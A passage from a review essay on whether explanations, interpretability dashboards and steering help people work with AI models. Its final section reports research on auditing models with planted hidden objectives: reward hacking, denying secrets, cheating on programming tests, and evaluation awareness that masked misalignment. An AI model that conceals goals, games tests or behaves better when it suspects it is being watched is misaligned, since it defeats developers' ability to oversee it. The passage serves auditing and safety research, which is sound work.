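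| Explanations | No significant effect | Larger gain over people alone |

In both periods, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the person or the AI, whichever was stronger, would have done better alone. The newer estimate of this loss uses only the 171 of 1,955 results that came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

The averages cover very different situations. One experiment in the 2024 analysis tested two tasks with the same kind of interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Across all the experiments, combining people and AI had a g of +0.46 relative to the better of the two alone when people were more accurate, and −0.54 when the AI was.

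Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, as models improve, it will become harder for a person and a model together to do better than either would alone. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone already did much better than the doctors it was helping.

In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations and suggested that researchers pay less attention to explanations. That suggestion may go too far, because they also suspected that the effect depends on factors such as the type of AI, and they had too few studies to check.

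The newer finding, that generative AI helps people more when it provides an explanation, is exploratory by its authors' own account. They tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked only small samples of this work.

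A more basic difficulty is that the finding concerns the gain over people working alone. In the doctor's example, explanations that merely persuaded her raised her score from 78 to 80, which would count as a larger gain. The authors report that dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results on both measures, but for explanations they report only the gain over people alone. So explanations from language models may be helping people spot mistakes, or just helping them accept advice that is usually right.

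Trials with language models will have to separate these possibilities. Neither the study by Everett and colleagues nor *RareLens* shows how much the model's reasoning contributed to the doctors' improvement. Chatbots usually give reasons unprompted, so the comparison group would need a version that gives only the answer. Researchers would also need to include enough wrong answers to measure over-reliance, which becomes harder as models make fewer mistakes.

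### When checking is cheap

People who accept an AI's wrong advice may have sensibly decided that checking it wasn't worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of a correct answer. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, they have little reason to check it.

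They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. As an explanation, it highlighted its path through the maze, and when it was wrong this path went through a wall. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 10 points to a participant, that solving a hard maze costs 4 points of effort, and that following the highlighted path costs 1. The participant has three options:

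accept the AI's answer: 0.8 × 10 = 8

solve the maze alone: 10 − 4 = 6

check the path, and solve the maze only if the path is wrong: 10 − 1 − (0.2 × 4) = 8.2

Showing the path changes the best option from accepting the AI's answer, mistakes included, to checking it. But in an easy maze, where solving it loses the person only 1 point, solving it alone is worth 9 points and checking the path is worth 8.8, so showing the path doesn't change the best option.

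The first experiment, with 340 participants, broadly fitted this account. Highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in hard mazes (50 by 50 squares) but not in easy ones (10 by 10). The researchers had also expected a reduction in 25 by 25 mazes but did not find one. The theory therefore seems better at explaining why explanations help than at predicting exactly when they will.

Further experiments varied the other quantities in the calculation. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to check, as a highlighted path is compared with written directions such as "left, up, right". People also relied less on wrong answers when the researchers paid more for correct ones. In the example, doubling the reward increases the advantage of checking over accepting from 0.2 points to 2.2.

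This may explain some of the earlier failures. Reading an argument about a logic question takes about as much thought as answering the question, so participants in Bansal and colleagues' study had little to gain from checking the argument. A saliency map is quick to look at, but no one can use it to verify a person's age.

A path through a maze is an unusually good explanation because, like a mathematical proof, it lets anyone who follows it check that the answer is right. A highlighted patch on a medical scan could similarly help a doctor who had overlooked a clot but recognises it once she looks there. It would not help her with a faint texture whose meaning she can't verify by looking.

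### Thinking before seeing the advice

A designer can also make people think before they accept an AI's answer, using what *To Trust or to Think* (2021) calls cognitive forcing functions. In its experiment, participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar and had fewer. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and explained its suggestions by estimating how much carbohydrate each swap would save and how similar it would taste.

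Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to wait 30 seconds, or had to click a button to see the suggestion. The analysis covers 199 people and treats the last three designs as one group.

| Share of correct answers | No AI | Advice shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
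| Best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice at once found the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time, compared with almost half for people without AI. Making people think first recovered part of this loss but did not improve their results overall, so they must have done worse when the AI was right. Because the AI was right about three meals in four, the table implies that people found the best replacement for roughly 46% of the meals the AI got right when they saw its advice at once, and 41% when they had to think first.

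This could still be worthwhile for the doctor if the mistakes she catches matter more than the good advice she rejects. However, people who said they enjoy demanding thought benefited most. When the AI was wrong, making them think first raised the share of best replacements they chose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which could easily be chance. The people who benefited most also liked and trusted these designs less, so a hospital that asked its staff which version they preferred might choose the wrong one.

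Forming an opinion before seeing the model's does not always help. In Chu and colleagues' study, people who guessed an age before seeing the network's guess had an error of 8.5 years, about the same as those who saw it immediately. The order also made no difference in Everett and colleagues' trial, where doctors improved either way.

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. The system would present evidence for and against the hypotheses the person is considering, instead of recommending an answer and defending it. If the doctor suspected either a clot or pneumonia, it would show her which findings fit each diagnosis and which didn't. With no recommendation to accept, she would have to weigh the evidence to reach an answer.

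Bansal and colleagues' experiment partly tests this idea. Some participants saw evidence for both a positive and a negative reading of a review. This seemed to reduce over-reliance in the pilot study, but in the main study these participants were no more accurate than people who saw evidence for one side only. The test is only partial because they also saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, which Miller would leave out, and because the AI chose the two hypotheses.

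Leaving out the recommendation can also lead to worse decisions when the model is right far more often than the doctor. She will sometimes weigh good evidence badly and miss a better answer that the model could have given her. She may also never ask the model about the correct diagnosis. Evaluative AI therefore seems best suited to cases where her own knowledge adds a lot, such as those that depend on a patient's history.

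### Explanations from inside and outside the model

The experiments differ in how much their explanations had to do with a model's internals:

| Experiment | Explanation | Source of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | All the weights | The complete model |
| Chu and colleagues | Highlighted pixels | Calculated from inside a neural network |
| Bansal and colleagues | Highlighted words or written arguments | Estimated from the network's outputs, or chosen or written by a researcher |
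| *To Trust or to Think* | Estimates of carbohydrates and flavour | Written for a simulated AI |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Path through a maze | Drawn for a simulated AI |

Explanations helped most clearly in maze tasks, where there was no model to interpret. The researchers drew a path that justified the AI's answer, and the path would have been just as useful however the AI had found the exit. Showing people the most complete view of a real model's internals made them worse at catching its mistakes.

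When a doctor uses an explanation of how a model reached its answer, she has to infer from it whether the answer is right. To do that, she needs to know which ways of reaching an answer are reliable. A justification of the answer itself lets her skip this inference, but it may conceal how the model works. If a model identified clots from the brand of scanner, a fluent argument about blood vessels would hide the problem, which examining the model's internals could reveal.

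None of these five experiments gave people the output of a sparse autoencoder or a probe. Orgad and colleagues argue that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels were active. Features with names like "fluid around the lungs" might therefore help her more than a saliency map. But they could also add to the overload that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected, especially if she saw dozens at once. In the closest test so far, by Karvonen and colleagues, such tools did not help Claude Opus 4.8 predict another model's behaviour.

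A trial with doctors could compare named features with the same number of plausible but randomly chosen ones, as Chu and colleagues did with their maps. If both sets changed the doctors' decisions equally, the named features would be working only by persuasion.

### What happens to skill

All of these experiments measured decisions people made with the AI available. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that their estimates don't cover longer-term outcomes, such as whether people learn or keep their skills. A doctor might read scans accurately with an AI model for years while losing the ability to read them without it.

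This loss might not show up in the hospital's results. Suppose her unaided score falls from 70 to 65 because she forgets how to read five of the ten scans that only she used to get right. If she accepts all the model's answers, she will still score 80. But the best score the two could reach together has dropped from 90 to 85, because neither she nor the model now gets those five scans right. Losing skill would reduce the potential for complementarity as well as her performance when the system is down.

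Explanations could also have the opposite effect. If they taught her to read five of the 20 scans that only the model gets right, her unaided score would rise to 75. The best possible joint score would stay at 90, because the model already reads those scans correctly. She might still get closer to it, if Vaccaro and colleagues are right that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

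Which effect dominates probably depends on whether she thinks about the explanations or only accepts the answers, as Salomon argued about computers in general. *To Trust or to Think* describes education research that supports this. Students who had to work actively learned more than those given easier, passive instruction, even though students preferred passive instruction and believed they had learned more from it. If this holds for doctors, those who find an explanation clear and helpful may not be the ones who learn from it.

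Generative AI can make it very easy to work passively. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a 2025 study of high school mathematics in which Bastani and colleagues concluded that generative AI without guardrails can harm learning. The finding is a reason to test experienced doctors, but it can't show what would happen to them, because they already have their skills and the students were still learning theirs.

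Researchers could test this by randomly assigning radiologists to work for several months with no AI, with a model's answers alone, or with answers and explanations, and then testing everyone without AI. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the answers had eroded skill, and comparing the last two would show whether explanations had protected or improved it.

Observing doctors after a hospital switches off its AI would be cheaper, but the results would be harder to interpret. The doctors might do worse because they had lost skill, because the cases had changed, or because they still expected the software to catch anything they missed. That expectation might fade within days, so researchers should keep measuring for some time afterwards.

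An undated note, *Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors*, suggests using explanations for teaching instead of during decisions. Its author had just finished a project on whether interpretability methods improve collaboration between people and AI, and concluded that "they aren't very useful". The note proposes using models as tutors in tasks where they outperform people, such as chess. It offers no data, but the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts did something similar. They were tested without help, whereas participants in these decision experiments could usually see the AI's answer.

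## Displays and controls connected to a model's internals

In most of those experiments, people saw an explanation beside an answer that they could only accept or reject. A more ambitious interface would show what a model is representing while it works and let people change those representations. Researchers have built several such interfaces but have seldom tested whether they help people get better results.

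### A chatbot's guesses about its user

A chatbot's replies can depend on who its user seems to be, often without the user knowing. For instance, some models may give worse answers to people who seem less educated. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) present TalkTuner, a tool that shows users the model's guesses about them and lets them correct those guesses. It works with Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open language model from Meta.

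To train probes, the researchers needed conversations with people whose traits were known. They found no suitable real ones, so they generated 13,900 conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status.

To read a trait, the system adds an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's latest message and records the activation at the last word. A probe reduces the activation's 5,120 numbers to a single score, z, and converts it to a confidence:

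confidence = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If z is 2, the confidence is 88%. The dashboard shows the most likely category for each trait with a percentage beside it. A user who disagrees can pin a category, such as "male", at 100% or 0%. The system then steers the model by adding 8v to the activations in ten of its layers, where v is the direction for that category. The chatbot then writes a new reply.

This direction comes from a second set of probes. The researchers trained these control probes on the activation at the end of the user's message, just before the model starts its answer.

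| | Age | Gender | Education | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Accuracy of control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Successful steering with reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Successful steering with control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The accuracy figures come from simulated conversations that the researchers did not use for training. For the steering test, they asked the chatbot 30 questions per trait and generated a reply to each under two contrasting settings, such as female and male. Steering succeeded if GPT-4 correctly matched the two replies to their settings, so guessing would score 50%.

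These results show that the settings change the replies in a recognisable direction, but they don't show whether the new replies are good. The simulated users are another weakness, because a language model told to play a woman may rely on stereotypes, which a probe trained on its conversations could learn.

### What people did with the dashboard

Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, asked the chatbot for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window, a version with the display, and one with both the display and controls. After six turns of conversation, the display was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time, well below the probes' accuracy on simulated users. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women.

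The dashboard's guess about a user could be informative even when it was wrong. One man noticed that it classified him as female while the chatbot was suggesting dresses, so the display apparently did show what was shaping the chatbot's advice. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases, though they don't report how often they occurred. For someone trying to understand the chatbot, predicting its replies is a more important function of the display than describing the user accurately.

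Many participants used the controls to run small experiments, and nearly half found biased replies. When one participant set his status to low, the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the best settings did not match her profile. The researchers had not anticipated some of these biases.

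On average, participants rated their desire to see the chatbot's guesses about them at 6.1 out of 7, and their desire to use the controls at 6.0. But five found the guesses uncomfortable to see, and seven worried about privacy, including that companies might use the guesses to target advertisements.

The study measured whether people felt in control, but not how well they could steer the chatbot. Participants had no target to reach, unlike those in Vafa and colleagues' test with pictures, and nobody scored the finished plans. The dashboard may even encourage people to rely on the chatbot too much. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had described them correctly, but a chatbot can represent a user's age accurately and still recommend a bad exercise plan.

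### Browsing neurons and editing concepts

TalkTuner can show only the four traits its designers trained probes for. Monitor, a tool from the non-profit research lab Transluce, covers much more. It displays a model's neurons, units that each compute one number, with a short description of what activates each one. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained another language model to write descriptions for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B.

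Towards Data Science's *Discover What Every Neuron in the Llama Model Does* explains that Monitor measures both how active a neuron is and how much it affects the output. Users can then strengthen or suppress the neurons related to a concept. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Jacob Steinhardt, one of Monitor's developers, described using it to investigate why language models often rank 9.8 below 9.11.

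Suppose Monitor showed active neurons described as "calendar dates". A user might suspect that the model was treating the numbers as dates, since 9/11 comes after 9/8. She could suppress those neurons and ask again. If the model then answered correctly, that would support her suspicion, which might not have occurred to her without the display.

Other tools let the public work with features from sparse autoencoders. Goodfire's *Understanding and steering Llama 3* introduced a chat window for adjusting these features, and Neuronpedia (2026) is an open-source platform for viewing and steering models' internals.

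Linus Lee, a researcher who designs interfaces for language models, wants to use similar methods for writing and research. His prototype, Prism, converts a sentence into a list of numbers and uses a sparse autoencoder to break that list down into features. To edit the sentence, Prism adds a feature's direction to the numbers and converts the result back to text. In one example, adding a feature for questions turned a statement about editing text into a question, but the result was ungrammatical and its meaning was slightly different.

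In *A notebook for seeing with language models* (2024), Lee also sketches a notebook that treats documents as collections of concepts instead of words. A user could select the concepts "AI" and "large industrial research projects" to find documents that contain both, save a combination as a new concept, and chart how often it appears over time. Lee compares this to how mathematical descriptions of light and sound led to new tools for artists and musicians. The notebook is a design exploration. Lee reports finding a surprising relationship between two concepts in his own data while preparing it, but does not report testing it with other users.

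### A doctor who orders corrections

All of these tools require the user to decide what to adjust. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes that an expert should be able to question a model and request a correction without knowing anything about features or neurons.

In his main example, a family doctor asks why a model has suggested a diagnosis. The system examines the model's internals and explains in medical terms that it linked the patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, which is common at that age. The doctor replies that this patient belongs to a group in which iron deficiency looks different. An AI agent then works through five steps:

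1. It turns her objection into a hypothesis about which parts of the model are responsible.
2. It locates those parts.
3. It tests several ways of editing them and picks the one with the fewest side effects.
4. It changes the model permanently.
5. It checks the result and reports back to her.

Barez wants to judge explanations by whether they help experts catch more mistakes, not by whether experts find them convincing. This test is sensible because explanations in the decision experiments often persuaded people of wrong answers. But he calls the agenda a proposal and "not a finished system", and according to the Foresight Institute's project page, he and his colleagues "will build" it.

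Making the change permanent may be the hardest step, because the expert can be wrong. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and the system explains that the model gave too little weight to the flight and to jet lag. Barez presents jet lag as the more probable diagnosis. But long flights also raise the risk of a clot in the lung, which can cause both symptoms. A doctor who ordered this correction could teach the model to overlook this emergency in later patients. The agent's tests for side effects would catch the problem only if they included such cases.

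It is also unclear whether the agent could make the edits. Barez suggests steering sparse autoencoder features as one tool, but when Basu and colleagues tried this on missed patient hazards, it changed no verdicts.

*Interpretative Interfaces* (Benabdallah, 2026) describes a design project based on the view that people understand a system more by handling it than by having it explained to them. Users would follow a word through a model's layers, see how its representation changes, and write notes on what they find, as medieval readers wrote in the margins of manuscripts.

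| Interface | What exists | Tests with users |
|---|---|---|
| TalkTuner | Working prototype | 19 people; attitudes and behaviour, but not quality of results |
| Monitor | Working tool | None reported in the sources above |
| Prism | Working prototype | None reported |
| Lee's notebook | Design exploration | None |
| Barez's correction system | Research agenda | Planned |
| Benabdallah's reading interface | Early prototype on GPT-2, a small 2019 model | Workshops planned |

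### Steering compared with prompting

A control of this kind should be compared with simply telling the model what to do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *AxBench*, using two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make the model bring each concept into its answers to unrelated requests.

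A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. The overall score is 0 if any rating is 0, as when a fluent reply talks about the bridge but ignores the request.

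The researchers also used AUC to measure how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text (guessing would score 0.5).

| Method | Average steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | 0.74 | – |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.62 | – |
| Vector trained to both detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.54 | 0.94 |
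| Difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Fine-tuning means further training on examples. The vector in the fifth row is built the same way as the doctor's vector for lung fluid. This method is among the best for detection but steers far worse than a prompt. Autoencoder features chosen by label scored 0.165 on average. An answer with no zero ratings scores at least 1, so at least 83% of the answers produced with these features got a zero on at least one of the three ratings.

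Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the best steering vector scored 0.57 and 0.52. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect steering to catch up with prompting in larger models.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) makes the result for sparse autoencoders look less bleak. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that many features had performed badly because their labels were poor. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", looked for features that were active mostly in posts with a particular tag, and used that tag as the feature's label.

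With these labels, steering with features from several forums did about as well as the LoRA fine-tuning in *AxBench*. Features nearly matched prompts in ratings for including the concept, but still did worse overall. Prompts also improved, possibly because the new labels were simpler.

Part of the gain probably came from choosing easier cases. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most 50 of the best matches from each forum and dropped rare tags, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled from a long list of existing labels. The new study therefore shows that some features are good controls, but it doesn't show that a user will find a feature for the concept she has in mind.

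Jørgensen and Hansen also say that they tuned the steering strength for each feature, while *AxBench* used one strength for all features. But *AxBench* reports choosing the strength separately for every concept, so tuning probably explains little of the difference.

### Why a good reading can make a bad control

It may seem odd that a probe can detect a concept so well and steer so badly. Suppose that the first number in an activation contains a concept plus some noise, and the second contains only the noise:

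a = (concept + noise, noise)

The best way to detect the concept is to subtract the second number from the first, which is the inner product with (1, −1). But in ordinary use, a stronger concept raises only the first number, so the activation moves along (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second number, so the later layers receive a combination that may rarely have occurred before.

Jørgensen and Hansen give a general version of this argument for using one set of an autoencoder's weights to detect a feature and another to represent it. The argument may also help explain why Chen and colleagues' reading probes were more accurate than their control probes but steered less well. Chen and colleagues instead suggest that the difference arose because the control probes learned from a wider range of tasks.

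Even a good direction can change more than the user intended. Say that the direction for high status is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for higher education is (1, 0). Their inner product is 0.6, so steering status down by 5 also lowers the reading for education by

5 × 0.6 = 3

TalkTuner treats the traits as independent, so a user who adjusts one could change others without noticing. Carter and Nielsen's vector for smiling had a similar side effect.

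Steering can also make a model say false things. When the researchers asked the chatbot how to get to Hawaii, it suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's status to low, it claimed that no direct flights were available. Which flights are available does not depend on who is asking, though suggesting a cheaper one might have been reasonable.

Stronger steering tends to do more damage. In *AxBench*, models followed requests less well as steering strength increased, whichever steering method was used. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products. A dashboard control would therefore need different limits for different features, because a strength that has little effect with one feature could ruin a reply with another.

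### What a label leaves out

A control labelled "lung fluid" looks as dependable as a volume knob, but the label is only somebody's summary of when the feature is active. Suppose that 100 scans in a hospital's records show fluid. The feature is active on 50 scans, of which 40 show fluid:

precision = 40 / 50 = 80%

recall = 40 / 100 = 40%

Precision is how often the label is right when the feature is active, and recall is the share of fluid cases in which the feature is active. An active feature on the doctor's display would be good evidence of fluid. But the feature misses 60 of the 100 cases, which few people would guess from the label "lung fluid", so an inactive feature would be only weak evidence that there is no fluid.

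Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to tags with a score that combines precision and recall. Lee used a simpler check on the labels that GPT-4 wrote for Prism, because GPT-4 tended to choose vague ones such as "coherent English sentences". For each label, he took the share of active examples that fitted it and subtracted the share of inactive examples that fitted it. A label that fits every example scores 0, so he could discard it.

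The results of checks like these depend on the examples used. Jørgensen and Hansen cite research by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the apparent meaning of a neuron changed with the texts used to study it. A neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and a description based on one collection of texts may mention only one. This is a particular concern for Monitor because it describes neurons. Features from sparse autoencoders seem to mix concepts less, but two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, so the features from one autoencoder are not a complete list of what the model represents.

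Choi and colleagues report that their neuron descriptions score about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics. That makes it practical to label a whole model, but it doesn't show that strengthening a neuron will have the effect its description suggests. The surest way to find out is to strengthen the neuron and look at the output. Jørgensen and Hansen's main argument for steering is that it provides this kind of test: if strengthening a feature makes the model talk about baseball, the label "baseball" probably doesn't just reflect the particular texts used to choose it.

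### When a control might be better than a prompt

People can only prompt a chatbot about things that have occurred to them. One participant had never imagined that a chatbot would have an internal model of its user and base its recommendations on it, and so could not have asked the chatbot to correct that model. This is the best argument for TalkTuner, but it supports the display more than the controls. Once the man who was offered dresses knew what had gone wrong, he could have typed that he was a man instead of using the controls.

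The results in *AxBench* also suggest using internals to detect a concept and a prompt to change it. But prompting a language model detected concepts almost as well as the best vectors did. Instead of using a probe, a display could therefore show a second chatbot's guess at the user's gender, based on the conversation. That guess may differ from what the first chatbot is representing. Researchers could find out which is more useful by testing whether the probe or the second chatbot better predicts how the first chatbot's replies change when the user's stated gender changes.

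Without being asked to, five participants compared the controls with writing prompts, and they preferred the controls. One was glad not to have to type out personal details "over and over again". A control can also change one of the chatbot's assumptions without changing the conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot how it would treat a poorer customer may get a careful answer about fairness. If they instead pin status to low and repeat their original question, they see what the chatbot does in that state, though steering can add errors of its own, as in the Hawaii example.

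Orgad and colleagues also see a use in fixing single faults without retraining the whole model, but they concede that such repairs are not yet fully practical. Developers might also want controls that users can't bypass by prompting the model. Wu and colleagues note that people can get past safeguards based on prompting or fine-tuning, but their benchmark doesn't test whether steering is harder to bypass.

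Many of the models that doctors and scientists use can't be prompted. A model that processes only scans accepts no instructions, and neither does a DNA model like Pleiades. Jørgensen and Hansen expect their labelling method to work on images and brain recordings as well as text. If the doctor found that her model was relying on the brand of scanner, she could not tell it to stop. Her hospital would have to retrain, steer or replace it, and a benchmark of chatbots can't show which of these would work best.

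## Using internals to judge whether an AI system can be trusted

If the doctor's model relies on the brand of scanner, somebody has to discover this before the hospital can retrain or replace the model. AI developers face the same problem on a larger scale when they decide whether to release, restrict or correct a model, because one with a serious flaw may behave well in every test they think of.

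*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* compares this use of interpretability to a mulligan, a second attempt at a bad golf shot. Developers examine what a model has learned before they release it, and if they find something dangerous, they discard the model and try again. To test whether its tools were good enough, Olah's team at OpenAI used an "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the pictures the network mislabels.

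Because the first researcher knows the answer, repeated games show whether the tools find problems reliably or only by luck. An ordinary audit can't show this, since nobody knows what the auditors missed.

### A language model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) played the game with a language model at Anthropic. They gave it the objective of reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting loopholes in how a task is marked) and trained it to conceal that objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later planted behaviours in a similar way. They trained a model on 40,000 invented documents describing its supposed behaviour, and it began to behave as described. They then trained it not to admit to the behaviour when questioned.

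Marks and colleagues had four teams of people investigate their model without knowing what was wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams found the objective. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively.

With only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. A team that used a tool productively also may not have needed it, because a model's conversations and training data can contain clues too. Training data seems to have been important for the AI agents that later investigated the same model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier agents relied on the data that had caused the problem,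 either during the investigation or to train their tools. Agents with the paper's new tool could succeed without that data, and did better than agents using the comparison methods.

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore largely replaced human auditors with AI agents, which can start fresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. Anthropic developed the agent for its assessment of Claude 4.

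### Internals compared with questioning

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third tailored its advice to the user's gender. A small language model acted as the auditor and guessed the secret from the evidence each elicitation technique produced.

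One technique gave the auditor descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. To pick out the informative ones, the researchers calculated

score = average activation × log(1 / share of text in which the feature is active)

A feature with an average activation of 2 that is active in 1% of text scores 2 × 4.6 = 9.2. A feature with an average activation of 5 that is active in half of text scores 5 × 0.69 = 3.5, so the auditor would see the rarer feature first.

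These features consistently helped the auditor, as did the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations directly into predictions of the next word. But the most effective techniques had the model continue an answer that the auditor had begun, and did not use internals.

Sheshadri and colleagues made a broader comparison. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, in Llama 3.3 70B:

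14 behaviours × 2 ways of planting them × 2 kinds of secrecy training = 56 models

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another language model write many varied openings for the target to continue. The benefit of internals depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models trained on documents and then given the milder secrecy training, tools that used internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the best questioning tool reached 86.6%. On models given the tougher secrecy training, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with tools that used internals than with chat alone.

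In one of these models, which was biased against AI regulation, an agent using chat found the bias in one of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoder features about regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it then found the bias in eight runs. Two questioning tools exposed it in 15. Another model cheated on programming tests. The features pointed to programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never discovered the cheating. A better tool wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the agent already had the evidence.

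These comparisons leave open whether an internal tool reveals anything that better questions wouldn't. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed the *Pando* benchmark to test this. They trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule about one to four of ten facts. Some copies learned to give the true reason for their decisions, some learned to give a false one, and the rest weren't trained to give reasons. An AI auditor saw ten decisions, usually with one extra source of evidence, and then predicted others.

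| Evidence in addition to ten decisions | Model gives true reasons | Model not trained to give reasons | Model gives false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Attribution (best method) | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

When the model gave true reasons, asking for them worked best. When it didn't, attribution, the kind of method Davies and colleagues used on knots, added about four or five correct predictions per hundred. The autoencoder features contained almost no information about which facts mattered, and a classifier using them to identify those facts did no better than chance. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI research agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the auditor, but its 78 experiments produced only modest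 further gains.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar dependence on what models reveal. It tested an AI auditor on models that handled clinical cases and had biases planted in them. When the auditor questioned the models, it more often found the biases that they mentioned more often (a correlation of 0.79). All three internal tools helped the auditor find racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding age bias.

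For most of these models, good questioning was a better use of an auditor's time than examining their internals. Internals have a clearer advantage when a model gives no account of itself or a false one, which is also when auditors most need help. Even then, the advantage is small, and it was measured on a two-billion-parameter model following artificial rules.

### What evaluators found inside Claude

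A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, a problem for developers of commercial models that these benchmarks mostly leave out. *Tim Hua's Shortform* recounts that, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers found it had become increasingly aware of being evaluated. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's safety report on the model, describes experiments in which the researchers suppressed the internal representations of this awareness and repeated their tests. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that subtracting an "eval-awareness" vector raised a misalignment score from 0% to 8%.

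An evaluator who saw only the 0% would have been too confident. But the 8% isn't necessarily the rate to expect in ordinary use, because steering can damage a model's behaviour in other ways. Steering by the same amount in random directions helps show how much of such a change comes from this general disruption.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed another way to look for unspoken suspicions. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One turns an activation h into a written explanation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

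error = ‖h − reconstruction‖²

Suppose the doctor's model could talk and had the activation (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the second model reconstructs (0.6, 0.1, 0.7) from the explanation "fluid around the lungs", the squared error is 0² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The trained systems captured 60% to 80% of the variation in Claude's activations.

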